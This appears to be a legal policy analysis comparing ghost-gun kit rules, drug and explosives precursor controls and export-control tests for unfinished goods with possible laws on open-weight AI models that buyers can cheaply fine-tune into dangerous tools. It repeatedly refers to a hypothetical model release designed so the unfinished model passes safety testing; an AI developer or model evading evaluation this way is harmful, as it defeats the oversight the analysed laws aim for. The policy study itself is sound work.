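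Another appeals court held in 2000 that "readily achievable", a phrase in disability law that also comes with a list of factors, "can hardly be considered vague". That decision is less helpful to ATF, since courts expect more precision from laws that can send people to prison.

Defense Distributed's *DD's Reply ISO MPI* (2025), a brief supporting an injunction, dismissed ATF's precedents as old decisions from other parts of the country that mixed two gun laws. ATF had one from the Fifth Circuit, whose rulings bind O'Connor, but conceded that the court had not considered this question. The company has a point about many of the cases, which concerned starter guns or weapons that had once worked, whereas O'Connor had to consider pieces of metal and plastic that had never been part of a gun.

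The 2015 decision is harder to dismiss, but it relied on the absence of confusion. ATF's evenly split classifications of AR-type receivers are weak evidence of confusion about the ghost-gun rule.

The vagueness ruling looks stronger for frames than for kits. Congress applied "readily" to weapons in the 1968 Act, so a judge who finds the word too vague for kits comes close to finding the Act too vague for starter guns. For frames, ATF itself added "readily" and "clearly identifiable".

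### How the ruling fits with the Supreme Court's

In *VanDerStok*, the Supreme Court decided only that the rule is not inconsistent on its face with the 1968 Act. Both sides told O'Connor that the constitutional questions remained open. The 2026 ruling does not contradict *VanDerStok*, because an agency can have authority over a product and still write a rule that is too unclear to enforce.

The two decisions are still in tension. The majority in *VanDerStok* had no trouble calling the Polymer80 kit readily convertible, which suggests that the term clearly applies to some products. Courts are usually reluctant to hear a vagueness challenge from someone whose conduct the law plainly covers, so an appeal might depend on how hard Defense Distributed's four products are to finish.

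It is unclear whether the government will appeal the ruling. The Trump administration's Justice Department had defended the rule in court, and Reuters' *Biden-era ‘ghost guns’ restrictions are unconstitutional, US judge rules* (2026) reported that the gun-control group Everytown Law expected a prompt appeal. Five days later the administration was still deciding, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ silence in major gun cases tests Second Amendment advocates’ trust* (2026). In September, CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026) reported that the president had stopped an appeal in a different case, about silencers and short-barrelled guns. The government normally has 60 days to appeal, a period that would have ended in mid-October. Searches in early December found no report that the government had appealed in the ghost-gun case or decided not to.

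ATF might also replace the rule. In April 2026, AmmoLand's *ATF to Keep Biden Era Frames and Receivers Rule in Place* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyers had learned no new rule was coming. Later that month, AmmoLand's *DOJ Reverse Course Again on Frames & Receivers Rule, New Rewrite Coming* (2026) reported that one was coming.

### The ground that applies only to guns

O'Connor also held that the rule violates the Second Amendment right to keep and bear arms. Since 2022, the government has had to show that a restriction on protected conduct fits the country's historical tradition of regulating guns. The parties did not appear to dispute that the amendment protects making and repairing one's own gun.

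The government cited colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) explains that O'Connor rejected the comparison because those laws were meant to prevent explosions and defective products, whereas ATF wants to trace guns and keep them from people who may not own them. He added that Americans commonly made their own firearms in the founding period. Everytown replied that nobody has a constitutional right to buy an untraceable kit without a background check.

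The Fifth Circuit, which would hear an appeal, has since made this ground harder for the government to challenge. On November 19, it held in *United States v. Deare* (2026) that the Second Amendment's text covers selling guns as well as owning them. It sent the case, a prosecution for unlicensed dealing, back to the trial court without deciding whether licensing fits the historical tradition.

None of this would help an AI developer, since the historical test applies to arms.

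### What vagueness would mean for an AI rule

The vagueness argument, by contrast, could be used against any American law that punishes people for releasing something too easy to finish. For example, a statute might forbid publishing a model to which others can "readily" add a dangerous ability, and require regulators to consider computing cost, time, skill and data. A developer, like the seller of the half-hour frame, would have trouble knowing whether the law applied.

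The developer would also have a problem that gun makers mostly don't, because the time and money needed to complete a model can fall suddenly when someone publishes a better training method. Drilling a frame will take about as long next year as it does now. A model release could be lawful when it happens and look unlawful a year later. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the date and method for measuring the time and money needed. They could also set a limit in hours or dollars, which would give developers clear notice but show evasive ones exactly where to stop. Gun companies had exploited ATF's focus on machining steps in much the same way.

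One trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so legislators should treat it as a warning about drafting, not as a ban on such laws. Courts also accept more vagueness when the penalties are civil and less when a law restricts speech, so it matters whether publishing a model is speech.

### Whether model weights are speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to laws that make people get permission before they publish. If a model's weights are speech, a law that requires a licence to release them would be very hard to defend in court.

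Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. When a licensing system covers speech, those protections normally include definite standards, a quick decision and prompt review by a court. They would make the regulator somewhat slower and limit its discretion, but the system would be more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech. Definite standards would also help defend the system against a claim that it is too vague.

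The main opposing view is that weights generally do not deserve this protection. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. People are unlikely to read billions of numbers to learn what a developer thinks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

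Other lawyers would protect models more strongly than Vagle's approach requires. An article in Lawfare describes language models as "pure speech", because they are models of expressive activity, and argues that the government should have to meet the strictest constitutional test to regulate them. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that developers exercise editorial control when they select training data and shape guardrails. This is a good argument against a law dictating which opinions a chatbot may express, but it seems much weaker against a law about how cheaply someone could train a model to help make a pathogen.

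The closest court ruling concerns files for printing guns. A 2018 New Jersey law restricts giving unlicensed people in the state digital instructions for making guns or gun parts on a 3D printer, according to The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the Third Circuit appeals court accepted that computer code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not presented enough facts to show its own code was expressive.

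Defense Distributed's *Petition and Appendix* (2026) asks the Supreme Court to settle a disagreement among appeals courts about when the First Amendment covers code. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the Supreme Court docket, *No. 26-184* (2026). If the justices take the case, their ruling could also affect model weights, although a court might well treat a printable design and a trained model differently.

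In a release designed to avoid testing, the weights may be the item with the weakest claim to be speech. The guide that comes with them is ordinary writing. The training script is source code, which some courts treated as speech in earlier disputes over encryption, and the dataset may consist of text that anyone can read. A law that directly banned the guide, script or dataset would therefore face stronger free-speech objections than one that regulated the weights. Lawmakers could avoid some of this difficulty by following ATF's rule, which regulates the part and uses any instructions only as evidence of how easily a buyer could finish it.

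Even so, Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

### Controlling the printer

Another option is to regulate the machine that makes or finishes the object, which some states had begun to do before O'Connor ruled. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Associated Press, June 2026) described a first-of-its-kind New York law that could require 3D printers sold for homes and businesses to include technology that blocks them from making guns. The California Assembly has passed a bill requiring similar software, according to TechSpot.

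A working block would stop a printer from making a gun, no matter who supplied the design, so the state would not have to find the supplier or argue about whether the file is speech. It would also reach people who never buy a kit. But it would go well beyond federal law, since ATF says people may still use a 3D printer to make detectable guns for themselves.

Printer users have good reasons to object. A printer receives instructions about where to move and how much plastic to deposit, which need not identify the object. The blocking software has to infer the object's purpose from its shape, and some gun parts look much like brackets or tubes. Strict software would refuse lawful jobs, while lenient software would miss parts that had been slightly altered or split into pieces. People who build their own printers could replace the software. If each design had to be sent to a company for checking,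 users would lose privacy, and businesses might expose unreleased products.

These objections are hard to weigh without measured error rates. Software that blocked most gun parts and almost never stopped anything else would be a minor nuisance, but if it stopped even one lawful job in a hundred, it would anger people who print all day. Someone would also have to decide which shapes the software must block, which brings back part of the vagueness problem. Printer controls also wouldn't affect a buyer who finishes a plastic frame with a hand drill.

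### Duties on companies that sell fine-tuning

The closest equivalent of a printer manufacturer in AI is a company that sells fine-tuning. The customer supplies a dataset, and the company trains a model on it using its own computers. A law could require the company to check who the customer is, screen the data and test the model after training.

There is some support for regulating at this stage. *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that export controls focus on model creation, although most capability spreads through fine-tuning and deployment. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful about export controls, but thinks that once a developer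 has published a model's weights, the controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

A fine-tuning company is in a better position than a printer manufacturer because the work happens on its own machines. It can inspect the data, stop a job and improve its checks without touching the customer's equipment. It can also test the completed model, which nobody could do before the original model was released.

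Customers can avoid these checks by running the training without the company. The buyer in the invented release could rent processors from an ordinary cloud provider that never looks at the data. A buyer with enough hardware wouldn't need to rent any, and others could use a provider in a country without such duties. The checks would work best against people who lack the skill to run the training themselves, but a developer that wanted to reach those people could supply a script that runs it for them.

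## How the law controls precursor chemicals

A precursor is a chemical from which someone can make a controlled drug, an explosive or a weapon. Most precursors also go into ordinary products such as medicines, fertilisers and dyes, so governments usually regulate suppliers rather than ban the chemicals outright, much as a law might regulate companies that sell fine-tuning. Some laws list chemicals and set rules based on how much people buy. Others limit how concentrated a product may be, set rules based on a chemical's intended use, or punish suppliers who had reason to know that a customer would misuse it. Governments have used these controls for decades, so there is some evidence on how well they work and how people get around them.

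### Lists and thresholds

The US Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug law, has two lists of chemicals that illegal drug makers use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Listed Chemicals and Federal Regulation of Controlled Substance Precursors* (2023), a guide for members of Congress, List I contains chemicals that are important to making a drug, including many precursors. List II contains mostly solvents and other supporting chemicals, such as acetone. Congress introduced the names List I and List II in the *Domestic Chemical Diversion Control Act of 1993*, a law aimed partly at methamphetamine.

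The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) can add chemicals to either list. In July 2026 List I had 42 entries and List II had 11, according to *Records and Reports of Listed Chemicals and Certain Machines* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A company must register with DEA before it makes or distributes a List I chemical, but not a List II chemical. Suppliers of chemicals on either list must keep records of the sales that the rules cover for two years.

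For many chemicals, the rules cover only sales that reach a certain size. An American supplier has to record a domestic sale of acetone if it reaches 150 kilograms, and an export if it reaches 1,500 kilograms. Thresholds for List I chemicals are mostly much lower, down to one gram for one chemical, and 22 of the list's 42 entries have no threshold, so the rules cover sales of any size.

Buyers can try to stay under a threshold by placing several small orders. For most chemicals with thresholds, a customer's purchases over a calendar month therefore count together, and a company with several branches must have a way to spot someone who buys a little at each. A supplier who splits a sale to avoid the paperwork commits a crime. Congress wrote this ban into the statute, whereas ATF had to use an advisory to deal with a similar trick, the separate sale of gun parts and jigs.

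Suppliers must also tell DEA about suspicious orders, such as those involving an extraordinary quantity or an odd method of payment. They must report orally as early as they can, before the sale if possible, and in writing within 15 days. If DEA has already sent them a description of a customer, they need its approval to sell to that person.

American law is stricter about a chemical that is nearly a drug. DEA can classify it as an "immediate precursor" if it is the main compound used to make the drug, or is made mainly for that use, and is a direct intermediate in making the drug. DEA must also find that control is necessary to prevent or limit illegal manufacture. It can then regulate the chemical as strictly as the drug. This is the part of drug law closest to the ghost-gun rule, but DEA names each immediate precursor in advance, while ATF often has to judge a part after someone has designed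 it.

Even with a list of controlled chemicals, regulators have to judge how easily someone could turn them into illegal drugs. The DEA can exempt a mixture that contains a listed chemical if the mixture could not easily be used to make illegal drugs and the chemical could not be "readily" recovered from it. A manufacturer applies for the exemption before relying on it, so it faces the uncertainty while waiting for a decision rather than while being prosecuted.

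The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking lists precursor chemicals in Table I and Table II, which governments can amend. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025), a presentation by the International Narcotics Control Board, counts 191 states and the EU as parties. Parties must monitor manufacture and trade, work with industry, and warn an importing country before a shipment leaves if that country has asked for warnings. The importing country can then check that the buyer exists and needs the chemical. The board's online system for these warnings covered nearly 28,000 shipments in 2024.

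### Concentration limits and suspicious purchases

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers chemicals that people can use to make explosives at home. As adopted, it restricted sales to the public of nine substances above set concentrations. For example, anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide at up to 12% by weight. A member state may license people to buy it at up to 35%, and above that only businesses and professionals with a genuine need may have it.

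Lawmakers considered the threat, the volume of trade, and whether a weaker product would still serve its lawful purpose and make misuse "significantly less likely" when they set these limits. They did not require the weaker product to be useless to a bomb maker. A limit on how cheaply others could complete an AI model would probably have to follow the same reasoning, because almost every capable model can be misused.

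A seller must ask professional customers for identification, their trade and the intended use, consider whether the use fits the trade, and keep the answers for 18 months. It must also report any suspicious purchase within 24 hours of judging it suspicious, even if it refuses the sale. The regulation's warning signs include a customer who can't plausibly explain what the product is for, wants an unusual combination of chemicals, or insists on paying a large sum in cash. This reporting duty covers the nine restricted substances at almost any concentration, and nine others that the public can buy freely.

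Two details would matter for open-weight models. The regulation covers any supply, "whether in return for payment or free of charge", so a supplier can't avoid it by giving the product away. Online marketplaces must have reasonable procedures for detecting and reporting suspicious sales. They don't have to monitor everything, and the regulation does not make them liable for sales that those procedures miss. A website that hosts models could have a similar duty, although it would usually know less about its users than a chemical seller.

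The regulation also lets authorities respond when criminals switch to different chemicals. The European Commission can add a chemical to the reporting list without a new law. In an emergency the addition takes effect immediately, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can still object. A member state can restrict an unlisted chemical on its own territory if it has reasonable grounds to think people could make explosives from it. Restricting a new chemical across the EU requires ordinary legislation.

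### Banning a purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose rather than by a list. It counts toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities of chemicals must also be consistent with the permitted purpose. This rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, covers every toxic chemical, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

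The convention does have lists, called schedules, but they determine what countries must declare and what inspectors check:

- **Schedule 1** covers chemicals that have served as weapons or are very close to one, and that have little or no peaceful use. A country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total.
- **Schedule 2** covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities. Countries declare plants that handle more than a set amount, between one kilogram and one tonne a year.
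- **Schedule 3** covers chemicals that could serve as weapons or precursors but that industry makes in large quantities. Countries declare plants that produce more than 30 tonnes a year.

A chemical can be a weapon even if it is not in any of the three schedules. Chlorine is unlisted because water companies and factories use so much of it. In 2023 investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the convention, found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had carried out the 2018 chlorine attack on Douma.

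The criterion also means the convention still applies when the schedules are out of date. After attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in March 2018, governments agreed to add agents of that type to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Using the poison as a weapon was already illegal during those 27 months, even though the schedules did not name it.

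A ban on purposes is harder to enforce than a list because someone has to prove the purpose. The convention's reference to quantities makes this easier. If a laboratory needs ten grams of something for research and holds ten tonnes, inspectors have reason to be suspicious without reading its internal messages. An AI developer who publishes a model and a dataset leaves no such clue, since the files would be the same size whatever the purpose.

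### What the supplier knew

Under American drug law, whether supplying a chemical is a crime can also depend on what the supplier knew. The Ninth Circuit's *Controlled Substance—Possession or Distribution of Listed Chemical*, a model instruction for juries in western states, sets out what prosecutors must prove for one such offence. The defendant must have knowingly possessed or distributed the chemical, and must have known, or had "reasonable cause to believe", that someone would use it to make a controlled drug. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant knew the chemical was listed.

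A person has reasonable cause to believe this if they know facts that would lead a reasonable person in their position to believe it. The jury must also consider the defendant's own knowledge and sophistication. A trained chemist might therefore be guilty for selling a drum to a customer when a new shop assistant who made the same sale would not be.

Another offence covers possessing any "equipment, chemical, product, or material" that someone may use to make a controlled drug, whether or not it is on a list, if the possessor knows, intends or has reasonable cause to believe that it will be used that way illegally (U.S. Code, *21 USC 843*). In a notice to industry, DEA (2025) warned that this law applies to possessing or distributing chemicals for making illegal fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. A related provision, *21 USC 842*, applies a lower standard to anyone who distributes laboratory supplies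 to an illegal drug maker, requiring only "reckless disregard" for how the customer will use them.

Unlike a list, offences of this kind don't go out of date when makers change ingredients. They also avoid much of the fair-warning problem that Justice Kavanaugh raised about gun kits, because a supplier with no reason to suspect a customer has committed no crime. But prosecutors have to show what a particular person knew, usually after the harm has happened. Duties to question customers and keep records make this easier, because if a customer gives an absurd answer about what a chemical is for, the seller's record of it is evidence of what the seller knew.

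A person who posts a dataset online has no customer to question. They may realise that somebody will misuse it, but it is much harder to show that they had reasonable cause to believe a particular downloader would. The offence would fit a fine-tuning company, which knows its customers and can see their data, or a developer that wrote a guide to adding a plainly dangerous ability.

### How makers get around a list

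The recent history of fentanyl shows the effects of a law that depends mainly on naming chemicals. The table gives the dates when Canada, the United States and the UN began controlling six fentanyl precursors. Chemical names follow the official lists, and the UN years are those of the decision to list.

| Substance | Canada | United States | UN |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPP | November 2016 | April 2007 | 2017 |
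| ANPP | May 2013 | June 2010 | 2017 |
| Norfentanyl | November 2016 | April 2020 | 2022 |
| 4-AP | November 2016 | April 2020 | 2022 |
| 4-piperidone | November 2016 | April 2023 | 2024 |
| Propionyl chloride | November 2016 | March 2026 | Not listed by May 2026 |

After the UN listed NPP and ANPP in 2017, illegal makers turned to other chemicals, including norfentanyl and 4-AP, and governments then listed those. DEA's *Designation of Propionyl Chloride as a List I Chemical* (2026) says that illicit manufacturers try to use unregulated chemicals to avoid detection and controls, and that propionyl chloride attracted them partly because it was unregulated. The dates alone don't prove that each listing caused the next switch, since makers may have been using some of these chemicals all along.

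Listing a chemical takes a long time even when few people object. The DEA first asked for comments on propionyl chloride in October 2023, proposed to list it in June 2025, and made the rule effective in April 2026, just under 30 months after it started. The proposal drew one opposing comment. Canada had controlled the chemical more than nine years earlier, according to the Government of Canada's *New and emerging drug threats in Canada*. A maker who couldn't easily buy it in Canada could therefore have looked for a supplier in the United States.

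China, an important source of these chemicals, has been extending its controls too. It added 13 fentanyl precursors to its export controls for the United States, Mexico and Canada in November 2025 and three more in May 2026 (Xinhua's *China tightens control over orphine-related substances*, 2026). In September it began requiring permits for two more drug-making chemicals (ABC News' *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). But Martinez (2026), in *Why China's Chemical Curbs Barely Dent Mexico's Fentanyl Supply*, argues that unlisted designer chemicals weaken the effect of these controls. As some indication of the scale of that trade, Xinhua reports that Chinese police have seized 27.7 tonnes of unscheduled precursors and 720 kilograms of drugs in 29 criminal cases since 2025.

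### Listing whole families

A designer precursor is a chemical with no known lawful use outside research, which drug makers use because the law doesn't yet name it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on monitoring and controlling drug precursors* (2025) describes the problem with listing such chemicals one at a time. Criminals can "tweak some molecules" to produce a new one, often before officials have listed the last.

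Governments have responded by listing groups of related chemicals together. In 2022 the UN's drug commission called for stronger action against designer precursors. In 2024 the UN listed 16 related substances, in groups of nine and seven, none of which has a known legitimate use. The United States took a similar approach in April 2026, listing one precursor together with its esters, isomers and salts (DEA, 2026). The regulation names eight of the esters as examples so companies know what to look for, but the entry also covers the others.

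An entry for a family of chemicals can cover a substance before it is listed by name. The United States listed 4-AP in 2020 along with several groups of its derivatives, so the listing covered 1-boc-4-AP, which the UN listed by name two years later.

The Commission wants to define a family of chemicals by a base molecule and a limited number of precise changes to it. Its proposal would ban designer precursors, but researchers could use small quantities after notifying the authorities and larger ones with a licence. It rejected a broader version, which would have covered many more changes to each base molecule, because enforcement would have cost more and some member states doubted they could cope. Companies supported action but wanted officials to identify every banned substance clearly, ideally by its registry number. The fair-warning problem recurs here, because a firm that sells thousands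 of chemicals can search its catalogue for a number much more easily than it can work out which products belong to a family.

The EU was still considering the proposal in June 2026, according to *Proposed EU regulation on drug precursors* (Bąkowski, 2026). Meanwhile, the Commission kept adding named substances under the old rules. In April, the EU's drugs agency announced controls on nine more precursors, to apply from September (EUDA, 2026).

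Officials can also watch chemicals without banning or scheduling them. INCB keeps a surveillance list of unscheduled chemicals, defined broadly enough to include relatives of the scheduled ones. It distributes the list through national authorities, which share it with companies rather than publish it, so illicit drug makers may find it harder to learn which substitutes officials are watching. INCB also runs a voluntary system through which countries warn each other of shipments that the convention doesn't cover. That system tracked more than 700 shipments in 2024.

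Listing precursor chemicals by family works because chemists agree on how to describe a molecule and its variants. No one has an equally exact way to describe related training data. Two datasets might share no sentences and still teach a model much the same skill.

### Whether the controls work, and for how long

The best-known evidence comes from Dobkin and Nicosia's methamphetamine study, *The War on Drugs* (2009). In May 1995 the US government shut down two companies that appeared to supply more than half of the precursors used by methamphetamine makers nationwide. Dobkin and Nicosia treated the sudden closures as a natural experiment. They compared the months before and after, using federal records of drug prices and purity, and California records of hospital admissions, drug treatment and arrests.

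As a result, the price of methamphetamine tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and admissions for treatment by 35%. Methamphetamine use among arrested people, measured by drug tests, fell by 55%. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in violent or property crime.

The effects were also mostly temporary. The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, hospital admissions and treatment admissions were approaching their earlier levels within 18 months.

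The study is persuasive because several independent records changed sharply at the same time. But it concerns one event in an unusually concentrated market. If the same amount of precursor had come from 200 small suppliers, closing two of them would probably have made little difference.

A later study of controls on small purchases is less encouraging. Some cold medicines contain methamphetamine precursors, so many American states restricted their sale, and in 2006 Congress set daily limits and made shops keep the products behind the counter and record buyers' names. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2014) found that the state restrictions reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by about 36% but had no detectable effect on how much of the drug people used. The restrictions apparently closed small laboratories while larger producers kept supplying the market. Closing the small laboratories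 still reduced fires and toxic waste.

The Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* reports that China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl that officials seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. Direct shipments almost stopped after China began controlling all fentanyl-type drugs as a class in 2019, but the controls moved the last stage of production to Mexico, where producers made fentanyl from imported precursors. American deaths involving synthetic opioids still doubled, from 36,359 in 2019 to 73,838 in 2022, according to DEA.

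Deaths then fell by about a third, from 72,776 in 2023 to a provisional 48,018 in 2024. A shortage of ingredients may well have contributed, but emergency treatments for overdoses had also become more common, and drug habits were changing. National death counts can't show how much of the fall, if any, was due to the precursor controls. When a commenter told DEA that its strategy was ineffective, the agency replied that it believed the new listing would help, but cited no measured effect.

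There is better evidence that the controls can stop individual shipments. In 2025 the UN's warning system kept traffickers from obtaining three tons of a fentanyl precursor. The United Nations' *UN drug alert stops shipment* estimates that this was enough for up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses. Such figures don't show how often a blocked buyer finds another supplier.

The EU's 2019 regulation on explosives precursors replaced one from 2013, which lawmakers thought had reduced the threat but had not adequately kept criminals from getting the ingredients. Member states had applied the old rules differently, so it is hard to know how much of the failure came from the method itself and how much from uneven enforcement.

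This evidence suggests that controls can cause a serious shortage, especially when a few companies supply most of the market, but that the shortage may last only months. For AI, even a delay that short could be useful if developers and governments used it to repair software or prepare other defences.

### Ingredients that don't run out

The methamphetamine price rose in 1995 because makers use up their ingredients and have to keep buying more. Each new order gives a seller another chance to notice something odd, and makers have to replace any drums that police seize. Officials can also compare what a factory bought with what it could plausibly have used.

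None of this applies to data and code. Someone who downloads a dataset can use it repeatedly and give away perfect copies without losing their own. The weight thresholds used for chemicals have no useful equivalent, because one copy is enough. A sales record may identify the first recipient but not the people who later get copies from that recipient. The methamphetamine market took months to replace two suppliers, but anyone who had saved a copy of a dataset before it was deleted could replace it within minutes.

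Controls on data and code would have to work mainly before the first publication, because listing a dataset or training recipe as controlled would do little once thousands of people had copies. The law could still punish the person who first published it, if prosecutors could prove what that person knew.

Computing power is different because a provider can sell each processor-hour only once and already measures it for billing. A government could require providers to record and report purchases above a threshold, as chemical suppliers do. But the buyer in the invented release spent less than $8,000, probably an unremarkable order for a small company training a customer-service model. A threshold low enough to catch that buyer would also produce reports on many lawful customers, and the provider would have to look at the data or the finished model to tell them apart.

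## Kits, parts and unfinished goods in export control

Once a dataset or training script is public, anyone can copy it, so a control has to apply before publication. Export control tries to do this by requiring people to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. It has long had to deal with parts and unfinished goods, because a buyer who can't get a whole weapon may try to get it in pieces.

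The United States has two main export control systems. The State Department's arms rules cover weapons and other military items on a munitions list. The Commerce Department's rules cover mostly dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce used these rules to act against two AI models in June 2026.

### Castings and forgings

The arms rules call the things they cover defence articles. Stony Brook University's *Where are complete versions of the ITAR and USML available?* reproduces the legal definition, which includes technical data as well as objects. The definition also includes forgings, castings and other unfinished products once their mechanical properties, material, shape or function make them "clearly identifiable" as defence articles.

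This test depends on what the object will become, not on how much work remains. A rough casting for a tank part can need a licence even if only a specialised factory could finish it, while a plain steel block is not a defence article even if its owner could quickly machine it into the same part. This is nearly the reverse of the American gun rule, which depends on how readily a buyer can finish the part. The difference makes some sense, because gun law is aimed at individuals with hand tools and arms control at governments with factories.

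The State Department has also dropped an export exemption for castings that civilian industry uses. An older version of its rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Forgings, castings and machined bodies*, exempted items "in normal commercial use", but the April 2013 wording, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), does not. The matching rule for imports, ATF's *Forgings, castings, and machined bodies*, has the same exemption as the older export rule.

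The identifiable-stage test would not work well for AI models. A casting for a tank part can become only one thing, whereas people can turn a base model into a tutor, a coding assistant or a hacking tool, and its weights don't show which it will become. Of the four properties in the definition, only function could apply to weights, and an unfinished model does not yet perform the dangerous function, which is why it passes its safety test.

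### "Specially designed" parts

Many entries on the munitions list cover whatever is "specially designed" for a named item, rather than naming every part of every weapon. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Specially designed* sets out a two-step test that lawyers call catch and release.

The catch covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible for" reaching the performance that the list controls. The regulation's example is an underwater vehicle for divers, designed to dock with a submarine. The catch also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software "for use in or with a defense article". On its own, that would include an ordinary screw in a tank, so the second step releases a part or piece of software if it meets any of five conditions:

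- The State Department has already ruled that it belongs under the Commerce Department's rules.
- It is a fastener or something equally basic, such as a washer, a spring, wire or solder.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as something used in a product that has reached production and is not named on the munitions list.
- Its developer knew that it would go into both listed and unlisted products.
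- Its developer made it for general use, with no particular product in mind.

If the control list names an item, that entry takes priority over a "specially designed" catch-all (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). When the Commerce Department took over export control of some military aircraft and engine parts from the State Department in 2013, it adopted the same definition of "specially designed" as far as it could (Federal Register).

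The last two releases depend on what the developer knew. The developer has to prove this with documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts, and can't use either release without them. "Knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness if a person deliberately avoided the facts.

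A rule for unfinished models could borrow this, so that a regulator wouldn't need to find internal messages to prove a developer's purpose. But this would be hard on a university group that kept poor notes, and a dishonest company could write a marketing plan for a defensive security product while preparing something else. The fourth release is also very generous for software. Almost any dataset that teaches a model to find software flaws is useful for both defence and attack, so its developer could truthfully say it expected both uses.

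### Controlled parts inside larger products

Under the arms rules, a controlled part stays controlled after someone builds it into a larger product that is not on the munitions list. Lawyers call this the see-through rule, because officials look through the product to the part. A foreign company that installs an American military sensor in a civilian aircraft generally needs American permission to sell the aircraft to another country, however little the sensor cost.

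The Commerce Department is more lenient with foreign-made goods. Under its de minimis rule, a foreign product generally falls outside American control if controlled American content makes up no more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few countries under the heaviest restrictions, and for some sensitive items any amount of controlled American content brings the product under control. A foreign machine worth $10,000 with $2,000 of controlled American parts is at 20%, so its maker could sell it to most countries without an American licence, but not to the most restricted ones.

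Both rules concern products that contain controlled parts, much like a harmless application built on a dangerous model. Neither does much to address the opposite case, in which someone adds the dangerous part last. A percentage of value would also be a poor measure for AI, since a dataset that cost a few thousand dollars might supply the one ability that matters in a model that cost hundreds of millions.

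### When customs treats an unfinished article as finished

Customs officers have to classify an imported object before they can charge duty on it. Most countries use the same classification system, the Harmonized System. Under one of its general rules, an incomplete article belongs in the same category as the finished one if it already has the finished article's "essential character" when it reaches the border. The rule also covers finished articles that arrive in pieces. For example, a bicycle without its saddle is classified as a bicycle, and so is a boxed one that needs assembly.

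The official notes extend the rule to blanks, which are objects with roughly the shape of the finished article that can be used, except in unusual cases, only to make that article.

"Essential character" is vague. In 1979 an American appeals court, in *Daisy-Heddon v. United States*, listed five considerations for an article with missing parts: the number of missing parts, the work needed to finish the article compared with the work already done, the cost of the missing parts compared with that of the parts present, the importance of the missing parts to how the article works, and whether the trade regards the import as an unfinished article or merely a part.

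These tests can conflict, as in the invented AI release. Its developer used 9×10^25 operations, and the buyer adds about one ten-thousandth as many. If customs lawyers compared the work remaining with the work done, they would call the published model finished. But if they considered how important the missing part is, they could call the model unfinished, since the buyer adds the dangerous ability. "Finished" is also an odd description because the same base model could have become a hundred other products with about the same effort.

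### One gearbox housing under each test

Suppose the munitions list names a military helicopter's gearbox and covers parts specially designed for it. An American foundry casts the gearbox's metal housing and machines it halfway. The part is clearly recognizable as the housing but still needs 200 hours of precision work. Later, a foreign manufacturer puts a finished housing, worth $20,000, into a civilian helicopter worth $2 million.

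| Test | Half-machined housing | Finished housing in the foreign helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable stage | Controlled, because its shape gives it away | Not relevant, since the housing is finished |
| Specially designed | Controlled unless a release applies | Controlled unless a release applies |
| See-through rule | Not relevant | Still controlled inside the helicopter |
| Minimum content, if the housing were on the Commerce Department's list instead | Not relevant to an item exported from the United States | Usually outside American control, at 1% of the value |
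| Essential character | Probably classed as a housing | Classed as part of a helicopter |

The rules differ most in how they treat a foreign helicopter with an American part. A part worth 1% of the helicopter's value can keep the whole aircraft under American control if the part is on the State Department's list, but usually not if it is on the Commerce Department's.

The half-machined housing would probably escape a test like the gun rule's, because 200 hours of skilled work is not quick or easy, but the arms rules cover it anyway. If the foundry instead sent an uncut metal block and a program for machining it, the block would not be a defence article, but the program could be controlled technical data. Unlike the 1968 Gun Control Act, export law can control instructions on their own.

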